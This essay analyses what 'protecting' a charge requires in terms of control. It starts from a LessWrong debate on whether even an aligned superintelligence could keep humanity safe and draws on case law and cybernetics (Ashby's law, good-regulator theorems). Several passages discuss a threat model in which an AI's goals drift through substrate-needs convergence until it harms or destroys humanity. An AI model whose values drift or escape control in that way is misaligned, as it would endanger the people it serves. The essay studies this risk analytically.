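# Protection as control: what a guardian must control to keep a charge safe

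## Where does the question come from?

To protect something is to keep harm away from it, and that takes some influence over what happens. A city guard who cannot bar a gate, raise an alarm or turn back an intruder protects nobody. But the guard can do the job well without controlling what shopkeepers charge, whether neighbours quarrel or whether couples marry or part. Protection seems to require control over some things but not over many others, which leaves open how much control it needs and over what.

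Parents, doctors, bodyguards and states all face some version of this question. It became a sharp dispute in a debate about artificial intelligence, where much depends on whether a very capable machine that cared about people could keep them safe. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo (2024) summarised an argument that it could not. He published the summary on LessWrong, an online forum where the risks of AI have long been discussed. He thought the argument deserved a hearing but took no position on whether it was correct.

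"Alignment" in Petillo's title means building an AI that wants things compatible with what humans want. He is writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means an AI that can maintain itself and shape the course of world events. He says much alignment research assumes that intentions define outcomes, so whatever a powerful enough agent wants will happen unless something stronger opposes it. The theory he summarises rejects that assumption.

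The theory, called substrate-needs convergence, holds that self-sufficient machinery will be selected for effects that sustain it and that eventually destroy biological life, whatever goals its builders gave it. Its most disputed premise is that an ASI would need more control to preserve its original goals against this selection than any system can have. This is why control became important in the discussion. If protecting people requires control that no system can have, even a machine with the genuine goal of protecting them would fail.

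The argument comes from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design. Remmelt Ellen, who learned it from him, set it out in *The Control Problem*, one of the texts Petillo drew on.

### The werewolf and the soldiers

One commenter under Petillo's post accepted the theory for the sake of argument and responded with a story. A villager cares deeply about the people in his village and routinely works to protect them. After a werewolf bites him, a shaman tells him that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster, no longer know himself, and kill everyone, including his friends and family. There is no cure, and once he changes, no cage will hold him and nobody will be able to fight him off. The commenter asked what the villager would do.

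The point of the story was that an aligned ASI might shut itself down if it discovered that it was bound to become dangerous. According to the thread, the villager would kill himself so that the others could live if he had little ability. If he had more, he would also make sure that no werewolf ever bit a villager again.

Landry objected that the commenter's story assumed the point in dispute. It began with a man who cares about the villagers and routinely protects them, which takes for granted that the ASI is aligned and stays aligned over time, and the theory denies that both can hold. Landry also asked on what basis anyone may assume that one entity can "protect" another at all. To protect an entity, he wrote, is to "control all relevant outcomes for" it. Protection therefore presumes control, which brings it under control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies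 how to steer a system's behaviour. Landry held that some of the limits of control theory are limits of logic as well as of physics, so superintelligence could not get around them, any more than it could allow a machine to take apart a black hole.

The commenter replied that "works to protect" had never meant controlling all relevant outcomes, and could not see why anyone would read it that way. Soldiers who defend a city from raiders, the commenter argued, break neither control theory nor the laws of physics. The commenter also denied making hidden assumptions. Petillo had asked what would happen even if an ASI were aligned, so an aligned ASI was a fair starting point, and the story is about a protector who does *not* stay safe. The commenter added that killing oneself to save a village is well within most people's control.

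Landry argued that soldiers protect a city, in the sense of controlling relevant outcomes, only if they control the raiders at least enough to keep them from entering and killing everyone. He granted that human soldiers may give their lives for people they care about without violating the laws of physics, but he asked whether an inorganic ASI could align itself with organic people "in an enduring way".

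The rejoinder is correct, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Landry began with. His gloss covered *all* relevant outcomes, while his example of the soldiers covers only one, which any defender of a city must secure. Everyone in the thread could agree that soldiers who let the raiders in and the citizens die have failed. But this does not show that the soldiers had to control everything else on which the citizens' safety depended, or that any limit of control theory applies to holding a gate.

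The commenter's reply also has a gap. Soldiers can defend a city without breaking physical law, so defending it is possible, but the defence may still fail, and the people in the city care about whether it succeeds. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "protect" means trying to keep someone safe or succeeding. Agreeing on a definition would still leave open how much control success requires.

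### The terms of the dispute

In this report, the *guardian* is the agent that protects, such as a soldier, a parent, a state or an AI. The *charge* is the person, group or thing it protects. A *threat* is anything that could harm the charge, whether or not anyone intends the harm, so a flood and a raiding party are both threats.

*Control* is enough influence over a system to bring it into, or keep it in, a chosen subset of its possible states. That subset can be very large, so one can control *whether* something happens without controlling what happens instead. For example, there are enormously many states in which nobody has sacked a city, and they differ in who is mayor, what bread costs and which streets are muddy. A garrison that keeps the city somewhere among those states has control in this sense, but it has determined almost nothing else about how the city lives.

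"Sufficient" is harder, because influence that suffices against one kind of interference may not suffice against another. In *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, a commenter called Dakara asked whether a man controls the placement of a chair in his own room. Intuitively he does, but someone might be hiding in the room and moving the chair, or playing with a powerful magnet next door, or the whole room might be a simulation. If control requires influence that would prevail in every such case, then nobody knows that they control anything, even their own arms. Dakara also considered a looser standard, on which we control whatever we can *reasonably* be said to control, but found it unsatisfactory. A man away from home, for example, cannot easily say how unreasonable it is to suppose that a burglar has got in.

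Petillo doubted that definitions were the real difficulty. He accepted a dictionary sense of control, a mechanism that regulates or guides the operation of a machine or system, and, minor quibbles aside, he was willing to concede that an AI-powered helper robot could control where a chair stands. He thought the two of them differed over the context in which the control had to work. That seems right, and it suggests that a claim of control is incomplete unless it specifies which states the guardian is keeping and against what interference. For example, a garrison may control a gate against fifty raiders but lose it to five thousand, so saying that it "controls the gate" is incomplete without some indication of the enemy.

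*Relevant outcomes* are those that affect whether the charge is harmed. Which outcomes are relevant depends on what counts as harm and on the period considered. For a single night in a city with raiders outside, the only relevant outcomes may be that the gate holds, the sentries stay awake and nobody lets down a rope. Over a century, they also include harvests, fevers, fires and the loyalty of soldiers not yet born.

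A guardian may also not know which outcomes belong on the list. A defender of the theory, writing in the same thread, pointed to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company had engineering practices and rules meant to prevent such things and two earlier crashes had made everyone more attentive. The defender speculated that a text message might have distracted a worker when the bolts should have gone in. Nobody would think to list a worker's glance at a phone under aviation safety, yet it can decide whether a passenger lives. Airlines may still protect passengers despite such gaps, and the same defender allowed that control procedures work for most kinds of problem most of the time.

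### Four things a guardian may control

The commenter and Landry both spoke of control but said little about what has to be controlled. There are at least four possibilities, and a guardian can often make up for weak control over one with strong control over another.

A guardian can act on the threat. Soldiers, for example, can drive raiders off, pay them to leave, or look strong enough to deter them from setting out. If this works completely, the guardian needs to do little else.

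The guardian can instead leave the threat as it is and block its path to the charge. A wall keeps raiders out without changing their strength or intentions. Locks, moats, quarantine and burnt bridges work the same way.

The guardian can also control the charge itself. The garrison can bring farmers inside the walls, impose a curfew, or march the whole population into the hills and leave the buildings to the raiders. Such measures can be very effective, but they take away some of the charge's freedom.

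Finally, the guardian must control itself. Sentries have to stay awake and sober, officers have to refuse bribes, and the garrison must not loot the city it was hired to defend. People who discuss protection tend to take this for granted because they assume the guardian is loyal and competent. But every armed guardian is a potential threat to its charge, and one that cannot control its own conduct may do more harm than the raiders would have.

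The werewolf story is about this last kind of control. The villager is the guardian, and at the full moon he will also be the threat. The shaman warns that nobody can overpower the monster, no cage can block its path, and the man will not be there to restrain it, which rules out most of the usual remedies. The obvious measure to take with the charge would be to send the villagers away, but the shaman doesn't mention it. The man still has control over himself until the moon rises, so he has to use it before then.

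The soldiers in the commenter's counterexample are a different case, because the threat they face comes from outside and the example assumes they stay on the city's side throughout. They are good evidence that a guardian can hold off an external enemy without controlling everything. They are much weaker evidence about a guardian that may itself change, which is what Landry's theory of substrate-needs convergence concerns, so the counterexample only partly addresses the theory.

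Self-control would also be a bigger task for an ASI than for a man with one body and one night to decide. Petillo's summary treats the ASI as a population of components. In the discussion, he distinguished the AI as a whole from the control system inside it, which has to govern both the AI's internal workings and its interactions with a far larger environment. According to *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, evolutionary feedback runs through many more physical signals than any control algorithm does. If so, an ASI with good aims might still fail to detect what its own parts were becoming.

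### How much, and for how long

The commenter called control theory irrelevant to the story but relied on control throughout their own defence. They argued that the villager's sacrifice was within his control and that nothing in the story required an agent to do what lay outside its control. Landry accepted that soldiers can protect a city at least to the extent of stopping the raiders. Neither thought that a guardian could protect anyone without influencing anything. They disagreed about how much control protection takes and how long it has to last.

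On the amount, another defender of the theory tried to mediate by suggesting that the two had different kinds of alignment in mind. One kind is directed at specified goals in certain contexts. The other is comprehensive care for everything that all surrounding humans and their descendants need to live, in every context they and the machinery might encounter. The mediator thought that engineers could build the goal-directed kind into a machine at the start, but that the comprehensive kind was physically intractable. On this account, Landry objected because he had heard "cares a whole lot about the people" and "routinely works to protect them" as claims of comprehensive care.

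The diagnosis explains Landry's reaction better than it supports his reading of "protect". A villager who keeps wolves out of the sheepfold and sits up with the sick cares about his neighbours and routinely protects them, though he comes nowhere near securing all their needs in all possible circumstances. If only comprehensive care counted as protection, no human being would ever have protected another. Defenders of the theory could accept that consequence for the strict sense of the word and still insist that an ASI has to meet the strict standard, because its actions reach the whole world and its mistakes could be fatal to everyone. But that would be a claim about an ASI's situation rather than the meaning of "protect", and it would need its own argument.

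The gap is wider on duration. The commenter needed the ASI to be aligned only for long enough to act, as the villager needs only the days before the full moon. Landry took "routinely" to imply that alignment had already lasted for some time, and he asked whether assuming alignment even matters if it may hold for an arbitrarily short time. The two answers given for the villager differ in the same way. He has to control one outcome once to save the village from himself, but to make sure that no werewolf ever bites a villager again, he has to control what happens in the forest, even after his death, for as long as the village exists.

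## When does someone count as protecting something?

Someone can be protecting a city on the day it falls. "She was protecting the city when the raiders broke in" sounds normal, but "she protected the city, but the raiders sacked it" sounds like a mistake. Likewise, a man may be crossing a road when a lorry hits him, but he has not crossed it until he reaches the other side. In the exchange under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, the commenter's "works to protect" described an activity, while Landry's gloss described an achievement.

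People who say that a guardian protects a charge may mean at least three things. On the *guarantee reading*, the guardian has to secure every relevant outcome. On the *effort reading*, it has to work competently to keep harm away, but it may still fail. On the *risk-reduction reading*, it protects the charge to the extent that it makes harm less likely. The amount of protection is then p₀ − p₁, where p₀ is the probability of harm without the guardian and p₁ is the probability with it. A garrison that cuts a city's chance of falling this year from 10% to 2% provides eight percentage points of protection.

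### Three guards

Suppose a guard keeps a city's walls in repair and its sentries awake for thirty years, and nobody ever attacks. On the effort reading, she protected the city throughout. On the risk-reduction reading, she did too, provided that an attack was a real possibility. She may even have prevented some attacks, since raiders who saw the walls may have gone elsewhere. The guarantee reading is harder to apply. Every relevant outcome was good, but she *secured* them all only if she could have stopped any threat that might have come, including an army ten times the size of her own, and thirty years without an attack do not show that she could.

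Suppose an equally competent guard fights well and loses to a force that nobody could have expected. She did not protect the city on the guarantee reading, but she did on the effort reading. She also did on the risk-reduction reading, because the city was less likely to fall with her than without her, even though it did fall. The last two readings leave out the city's fall, which matters a great deal to the citizens. We would naturally say that she protected the city for years and then failed to, through no fault of her own.

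A careless guard sleeps on duty and leaves the gate unbarred, but the raiders take the wrong road in fog and the city survives. He did not protect it on either the guarantee or the effort reading. He may still have reduced the risk. If the raiders knew nothing about him and he would have slept through their arrival, he did not reduce it. If they had stayed away for years because they saw a lantern in his tower, he did, though a lantern on a timer would have worked as well. Reluctance to give him credit is mostly about whether he deserves praise, but something can protect without deserving praise, as a scarecrow protects crops.

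| Case | Guarantee | Effort | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks a competent guard's city | Only if she could have met any threat | Yes | Yes, if an attack was possible |
| A larger force overwhelms a competent guard | No | Yes | Yes, although the city fell |
| A careless guard's city survives by luck | No | No | Only if his presence kept someone away |

Soldiers who turn back the only raiders who come have succeeded, even if a bigger army would have beaten them. The guarantee reading is appealing partly because it seems callous to call the city protected in the second case.

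### What courts ask of a guardian

To decide when a guardian is at fault, lawyers distinguish an obligation of *result* from an obligation of *conduct*. A person breaks the first by failing to bring something about, and the second by not trying properly. A builder who has promised a finished house owes a result, while a doctor usually owes careful treatment but not a cure.

The International Court of Justice (2007) applied the distinction in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a case about states' duty to prevent genocide. Bosnian Serb forces had killed the Muslim men of Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia and Herzegovina argued that Serbia was responsible. The judges ruled that the duty to prevent is one of conduct, because no state can be obliged to succeed whatever the circumstances. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, and it breaks the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures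 that were within its power and might have helped.

How much a state must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. The International Court of Justice said that this capacity varies with distance, the strength of political and other links, and what international law allows the state to do. A neighbour that pays and arms a militia must therefore do more than a country on another continent that has never dealt with the militia.

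The International Court of Justice's ruling on Serbia shows that a state can owe protection to people whose fate it influences but does not control. According to the court's own summary, the judges found no proof that Serbia had ordered the massacres or exercised "effective control" over the operations in which they took place, so they did not attribute the genocide to it. But they found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide. Serbia had closer links to the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Genocide Convention, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. Serbia claimed to have been powerless, but the judges replied that nobody had to prove it definitely had the power to stop the killing. It was enough that Serbia had means and plainly refrained from using them. "Effective control" is a legal test of who directed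 an operation, so the finding does not mean that Serbia could not have prevented the massacres.

The judges also held that a state cannot escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed. One of their reasons was that several states, each doing what it could, might together have succeeded even if no single state could.

Results still matter in two ways. A state breaks the duty only if genocide happens, so one that ignores a serious risk incurs no responsibility if no genocide follows, much like the careless guard whose raiders got lost. Results also matter for compensation. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty by not trying to prevent the genocide, but it made compensation depend on whether trying would have worked. It could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide, so it gave Bosnia a declaration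 of the breach but no money.

The ruling is a limited guide to protection in general. The judges confined it to the Genocide Convention and said that the duty to prevent varies from treaty to treaty. Forlati points out in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that courts usually avoid spelling out what duties of this kind require, and that the judges here said only that manifest breaches count.

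In *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the police had failed to protect a family from a London schoolteacher, Paul Paget-Lewis. He had formed a disturbing attachment to a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in March 1988 he shot Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father, Ali. The police had met the school five times the previous spring and knew about the attachment, some graffiti and a theft of school files. Later someone vandalised the family's home. Paget-Lewis had also reportedly told education officials that he might do "a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a mass shooting in 1987. The family argued that the police had missed a series of chances to stop him.

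The European Court of Human Rights held that when the police know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's criminal acts, they must take the measures within their powers that might reasonably be expected to avoid it. The court rejected the British government's view that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach this duty. But it also refused to put an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, because people are unpredictable and the police have many demands on their time. The police must also respect suspects' rights, including the presumption of innocence, so they could not simply lock up everyone who might prove dangerous.

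The judges found no violation. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and judged that he was not mentally ill, nothing tied him to the vandalism, and his threats seemed at the time to be directed more at the deputy headmaster than at the Osmans. The judges also doubted that searching his home or trying to detain him would have worked. This doubt is somewhat inconsistent with the later refusal to let Serbia argue that acting would have been futile, but the police had tried to assess the danger, whereas Serbia had ignored an obvious one.

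The International Court of Justice, in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), set a stricter standard when the charge was the whole climate system, but the duty remained one of conduct. States must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, a standard the judges called "stringent" and said required heightened vigilance. A state can meet it even if the harm still happens. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the opinion was unanimous and that parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence, in line with their respective capabilities, which is close to what the same court had said about Serbia's capacity to influence events. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, a law firm's analysis, describes the duties under the United Nations climate convention as a mixture, with obligations of result for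 matters such as reporting and obligations of conduct for best efforts. The law can reasonably demand a result where the guardian controls it, as with an inventory of a state's own emissions, which it can compile whatever others do. It can reasonably demand effort where the guardian does not control the result, as with the temperature of the atmosphere, which no state can fix alone.

All of this supports using the effort reading to decide when to blame guardians, but it is weaker evidence about what protection is. Ali Osman died, and a finding that the police behaved reasonably does not mean that they protected him.

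### The fielder and the wall

The risk-reduction reading relies on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is awkward when something else would have done the guardian's job. In an example John Collins discussed in *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), a fielder catches a ball flying towards a window. A brick wall between him and the window would have stopped the ball if he had missed it. Did he prevent the ball from breaking the window?

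On the simplest test of causation, a fielder who catches a ball heading for a window does not protect the window if a wall behind him would have stopped the ball anyway. Collins introduces this test in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* with a girl who throws a rock at a bottle. Her throw seems to count as a cause of the breakage if the bottle would not have shattered without it. The fielder's catch makes no such difference, because the window would have survived without it. But the ball never reaches the wall, so the wall does nothing to protect the window either.

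If a second fielder stands there instead of the wall, we are much more tempted to credit the first, even though the second would probably have made the catch. This is probably because a fielder might fail to stop the ball, while a brick wall would not. If the second fielder drops one catch in five, the first has reduced the window's chance of breaking from 20% to zero by catching the ball. With the wall behind him, he has reduced it by almost nothing. The risk-reduction reading handles both cases well, as long as p₀ includes whatever backup was really there.

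Comparing what happens with and without a guardian works less well when there are two garrisons, each able to hold the city alone. Removing either one leaves the city safe, so a comparison that removes one at a time credits neither, although the city is obviously better protected than it would be with no soldiers. Here one has to ask what would happen if both were gone. The International Court of Justice faced the opposite problem with several states, each too weak to prevent a genocide alone but perhaps strong enough together.

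Backup also reduces how much any one guardian has to control. The fielder can miss because the wall is there, and either garrison can fail on a given night because the other backs it up. The city may then be very safe even though no single guardian controls its safety.

### Dangers that never arrive

The careless guard's city came to no harm, but few people who knew about the open gate would have called the city safe. Philip Pettit explains part of this in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), where he argues that some goods require a benefit to be secure in other possible situations as well as the actual one. Friendship is an example. A man who helps me only while it suits him may give me all the help I ever need, but he isn't much of a friend, because he would have dropped me if helping had stopped suiting him.

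Protection seems to be a good of this kind. The guard of the quiet city protected it because her gate would have held if raiders had come. The careless guard did not protect his city, because it would have fallen if the fog had lifted an hour earlier. This is also a reason not to rely on probabilities alone. Citizens may reasonably want to be secure against betrayal by the captain of the guard even if they think it very unlikely.

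Robust protection requires that the guardian would succeed across a range of possible situations, but not all of them. The range might be any raiding party of up to five hundred, in any season, by day or night. A guardian that fails outside that range may still have protected its charge within it, just as a friend who would give up my secrets under torture is still my friend. The guarantee reading is the extreme case in which the range includes every possible situation.

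Someone has to set the range, a difficulty that writers on national security have also faced. Arnold Wolfers complained in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) that the phrase could mean different things to different people. David Baldwin built on this in *The Concept of Security* (1997) by listing the questions that any claim of security leaves open: for whom, for which values, from which threats, to what degree, by what means, at what cost and over what period.

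"The garrison protects the city" leaves all of Baldwin's questions open. The garrison may or may not protect the farmers outside the walls. It may protect the citizens' lives but not their trade or liberty, and protect them from raiders but not from fire. A wall that fails once in a century is good enough for some purposes and useless for others. The test in *Osman* settles Baldwin's questions fairly exactly. It covers a threat to an identified person's life from someone else's criminal acts, and it requires the police to do what they reasonably can about a real and immediate risk. Saying that an ASI would protect "people" settles hardly any of them. On the guarantee reading, the ASI would protect everyone, and everything they need, completely and from every threat. One can ask for that, but the word "protect" doesn't require it.

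### Safer than with no guardian

In the 2024 thread, one commenter used a risk-reduction argument to defend an aligned ASI against the objection that it could not foresee everything. It might overlook one person, who becomes a bioterrorist and kills everybody, but the commenter argued that the same person could have done this more easily in a world without an ASI, because humans are worse at prediction. The commenter compared the ASI to a guardian angel, which might not know everything, but most people would expect their lives to go better with one.

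A missed threat makes a guardian worse than none only if someone would have caught the threat in the guardian's absence. That can happen, for instance, when a city hires a garrison, disbands its own militia and stops watching the road. The objection that an ASI would miss some threats is therefore incomplete unless it also shows that someone would have caught them without the ASI.

The comparison fails, however, if the guardian adds dangers of its own. Suppose raiders have a 10% chance of sacking an undefended city, and a garrison would stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The danger from raiders drops to 1%. But the garrison may also mutiny and sack the city itself, with probability g. If the two dangers are independent, the city's total risk is now

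0.01 + 0.99g.

The total risk is below the original 10% only if g, the chance of mutiny, is less than about 9.1%. With a 5% chance of mutiny, the total is about 6% and the garrison is worth having. With a 15% chance, it is nearly 16% and the citizens would be safer without a garrison. Greater skill against raiders barely helps, because even a perfect defence can remove at most the original 10%.

The bioterrorist example looks so favourable because the commenter treated an ASI whose values changed as a separate case. A guardian whose values stay good could also cause harm through the side effects of its own existence, as Landry argued in reply. He added that a single mistake by something so powerful might kill everyone. That is a strong reason to insist on a very small g, but not to insist that the ASI control every outcome, because a world without an ASI also runs some risk that everyone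 dies, and the two risks still have to be compared.

The result also depends on what "without the guardian" means. If the alternative to a well-meaning ASI is nobody building one, p₀ includes the risk of pandemics, wars and other harm people do to each other. If the alternative is somebody else building a hostile one, p₀ is much higher, and even a rather dangerous guardian could be an improvement.

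### Where the argument needs a guarantee

Landry's argument about protection has a simple form:

1. To protect a charge, a guardian must control all relevant outcomes for it.
2. No system can control all relevant outcomes.
3. Therefore no system, however intelligent, can protect anyone.

Only the first premise depends on reading protection as a guarantee. The second is about the limits of sensing, prediction and action, so someone who understands protection as effort or risk reduction can accept it too. The commenter who mentioned the guardian angel more or less accepted it, answering that an ASI could not prevent all the relevant kinds of harm that its own existence might cause, and that almost nothing could. The conclusion follows only if the first premise is true, and in that case it applies to human guardians as well as machines.

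Landry's argument may not need the word "all". When the commenter summarised him as saying that an ASI could not predict 100% of all future outcomes, Landry objected that adding "100%" and "all" made the claim irrelevant. He wrote that it would be enough to predict some relevant things reasonably well in a reasonable time, but that an ASI could not do this for certain critical matters, such as whether its own existence would lead to the near-total extinction of humanity within a few hundred years.

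That suggests a better first premise: a guardian protects people only if it controls the outcomes their survival depends on, including the effects of its own presence. Someone who holds the risk-reduction reading could accept something close to this, since those effects, if uncontrolled, might kill more people than the guardian saves. But the second premise would then have to change too, because pointing out that nothing can control everything would no longer be enough. A defender of the theory would have to show that an ASI can't control these particular outcomes.

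## How much control does it take to keep one thing within safe limits?

Landry was right that some limits on control follow from logic. The best known comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked how a living thing survives in a dangerous world, and proved that it needs at least a certain number of responses. The result holds for any guardian, however clever it is and whatever it is made of, so it is a natural place to look for a proof that protection is impossible.

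Ashby began with *essential variables*, such as blood volume or body temperature, which must stay within a certain range for the organism to live. Disturbances, such as a cold wind or a predator's bite, can push them out of that range. Regulation is whatever comes between the disturbances and the essential variables and keeps those variables in range. A tortoise regulates with its shell, and a fencer without armour does so by watching the opponent and parrying.

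Suppose a buyer tests two heated water-baths for a day and compares their temperature records. One record varies so much that the buyer can work out when somebody added cold water. The other is almost flat, and that bath is better because its record doesn't show when this happened. Similarly, people in a well-guarded city can't tell from their daily lives whether raiders came in the night. Ashby therefore described regulation as blocking the flow of *variety*, the number of distinguishable possibilities, from the disturbances to the essential variables.

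### The law of requisite variety

Ashby framed his argument as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance selects a row, the regulator sees the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always selects the same column, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose a city faces 12 possible attacks, its garrison has 3 responses, and each response leads to a different outcome against each attack. The garrison can then get the same outcome against at most three attacks, one for each response, so the 12 attacks must lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the garrison would need 12 responses. This is the *law of requisite variety*, which Ashby summed up by saying that only "variety can destroy variety".

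On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction. Twelve attacks have about 3.58 bits of variety and three responses have about 1.58, so the outcomes have at least 2 bits, or four possibilities.

Counting possibilities is too crude if some attacks are much likelier than others, so Ashby also proved a version that uses *entropy*. Entropy measures how uncertain something is, in bits: it is 0 if the same thing always happens and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. Write H(D) for the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) for that of the responses and H(E) for that of the outcomes. Then

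H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R),

where H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once one knows the disturbance. The assumption is similar to the one about columns: if the response is fixed, the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances.

The middle term matters because variety only helps if the guardian matches its responses to the disturbances, which requires information about them. A garrison that chooses its responses by rolling dice has plenty of variety, but knowing the attack doesn't help predict its response. H(R|D) then equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and all the uncertainty in the attacks reaches the city.

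One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. He gets his news from ten signallers, who can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day. At two bits a letter, together they can deliver 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy can produce ten million. The general cannot match more than a small fraction of what the enemy might do, however brilliant he is, although generals with far worse communications have won wars.

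Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators. One man can take in and respond to only so much, so Ashby put Hitler's power of regulation at that of a single man, though people commonly said he had total control over Germany. Ashby admitted that the claim still had to be tested. A dictator can have almost anyone arrested. He can control a few things about everyone's life, but he can't control most of it, and whether that is enough depends on what he wants.

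### Counting only what matters

The law is a fact about tables, so no invention could overturn it, and it would apply to an ASI too. But how much control it requires depends on which outcomes we count as different.

In the example with 12 attacks, every attack left the city in a different state unless the garrison changed its response. People in a real city would not care about most of the differences. Nine of the attacks might be assaults on the gate, with rams, axes, oxen and so on. If the gate is shut, one leaves it scorched, another dents it and a third leaves a broken ram in the road, but these are all the same outcome to someone who only cares whether the city stands or falls.

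Suppose that the garrison has enough men for only one response at a time, and that its responses work as follows.

| Attack | Shut the gate | Man the walls | Open the sluices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds of assault on the gate | Stands | Falls | Falls |
| Ladders at night | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| A tunnel | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| Fire arrows | Falls | Falls | Stands |

The garrison still has only three responses to 12 attacks, but the city now stands every time. Since no response stops more than nine of the attacks, the garrison needs at least two responses, and in this table it needs all three. It needed 12 responses when every difference counted. It also needs less information, because it only has to notice the three exceptions and doesn't have to know which of the nine assaults is coming.

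Ashby allowed for an outcome to appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes from the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses to 1/k of that. Outcomes repeat partly for physical reasons, since a thick gate resists both axes and rams, and partly because we choose to treat a scorched gate and a dented one as equally good.

To argue from requisite variety that protection is impossible, one would therefore have to show that people's safety depends on a great many fine distinctions and that few of the threats to it share a remedy. "All relevant outcomes" could mean two outcomes or millions. The law does not specify which, although the number greatly affects how much control it requires.

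A regulator needs the right responses as well as enough of them. A garrison with 50 responses may have none that puts out a fire. Low variety in outcomes is also not good in itself, because a city that falls to every attack has only one outcome. Ashby avoided this problem by marking some values of the essential variables as acceptable and judging a regulator by whether it kept the variables within those values.

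### Does a guardian need a model of the world?

Requisite variety limits what a guardian can do with the responses it has. Conant and Ashby (1970) appear to add a requirement on how much it must know. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they claimed that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system has to make a model of it. If that model had to include everything that could affect the charge, protecting a whole population would be very difficult.

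In Conant and Ashby's proof, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose that in a given state, the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by always taking the action that leads to whichever of them is more common overall, so an optimal regulator doesn't alternate in this way. It might still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome, but that would be needlessly complicated. Without that complication, the regulator follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, which Conant and Ashby called a model.

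That is a very thin kind of model. A guard who shuts the gate when raiders approach and opens it when they leave has one, and so does a brick wall, which assigns the same response to every state. Defining success by entropy also has the odd result that a garrison that surrenders to everyone counts as a perfect regulator.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, complained that the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that its proof assumes the regulator already knows the exact state of the system. Even with that assumption fixed, the theorem shows only that an optimal regulator behaves as if it had worked out the state and then acted on it, not that it actually does this internally.

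Wentworth repaired the first problem by letting the regulator have imperfect evidence. The simplest regulator that makes the best decisions then acts only on the probabilities that the evidence supports. He needed further conditions to show that a regulator must store a model. In an example that meets them, an officer reads scouts' reports in the morning and must make the best decision he can at night. Paper is scarce, so he writes down as little as he can. Depending on the night's news, he may face many different decisions, enough that any difference in what the reports imply about the enemy would affect at least one of them. Wentworth proved that under such conditions, the officer's notes must contain exactly the probabilities that the morning's reports support, though they may be written in any code.

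How much a guardian must model depends on how many different decisions it may face. A lock needs almost no information, and an officer who only decides whether to shut the gate at dusk needs just one word. An ASI responsible for everything people need would have to know an enormous amount.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, found a version of the theorem that covers both extremes. They start with an agent, its environment and a *good set* of states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a region that the agent and environment together never leave once in it. An observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them whenever its sensors receive something new. A belief here is a list of the states the environment might be in,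 given the agent's own state.

Some of these beliefs are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so can have only one belief, roughly that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. The belief never changes, and attributing it to the doorstop tells an observer little. A detective questions witnesses and rules out suspects, so attributing changing beliefs to the detective helps an observer understand how the case gets solved. The theorem applies to deterministic systems that evolve in steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend it. It also leaves the observer to choose the good set. But it does show that not every guardian needs to contain a detailed picture of the world.

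We can calculate the minimum information a guardian needs to do better than a doorstop. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about *blind* policies, which ignore the state of the environment. If a policy reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, the extra reduction cannot exceed the information its actions carry about that state. Earplugs are a blind policy against noise. Noise-cancelling headphones can do better, but they have to measure the incoming sound and produce its opposite.

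The post illustrates this with a computer that picks a random string of five bits. A player then enters a string, and if the two match, the computer prints all zeros. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. If the player sees none of the computer's bits before entering hers, she can reduce the entropy of the output only from 5 bits to 4.94. If she sees the first two, she can reduce it to 4.63, and if she sees all five, she can reduce it to zero.

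So a guardian needs information only about the disturbances that its walls and locks fail to stop, in just enough detail to choose the right response. The raiders' songs and quarrels don't matter unless they affect when or how the raiders come. But the guardian may not know in advance what matters, as with the aircraft that lost its door.

A guardian can avoid some of this difficulty by defending close to the charge. A gate stops anyone who can't get through it, whatever their reason for coming. But the guardian then has less time to respond. Conant and Ashby illustrated this with a cow. A centre in its brain generates heat when its blood gets too cold. This works against any cause of cold, but only after the blood has started to cool. Nerves in the cow's skin detect a cold wind and start the process sooner, so if icy air blows past the cow, its blood may get warmer without cooling first.

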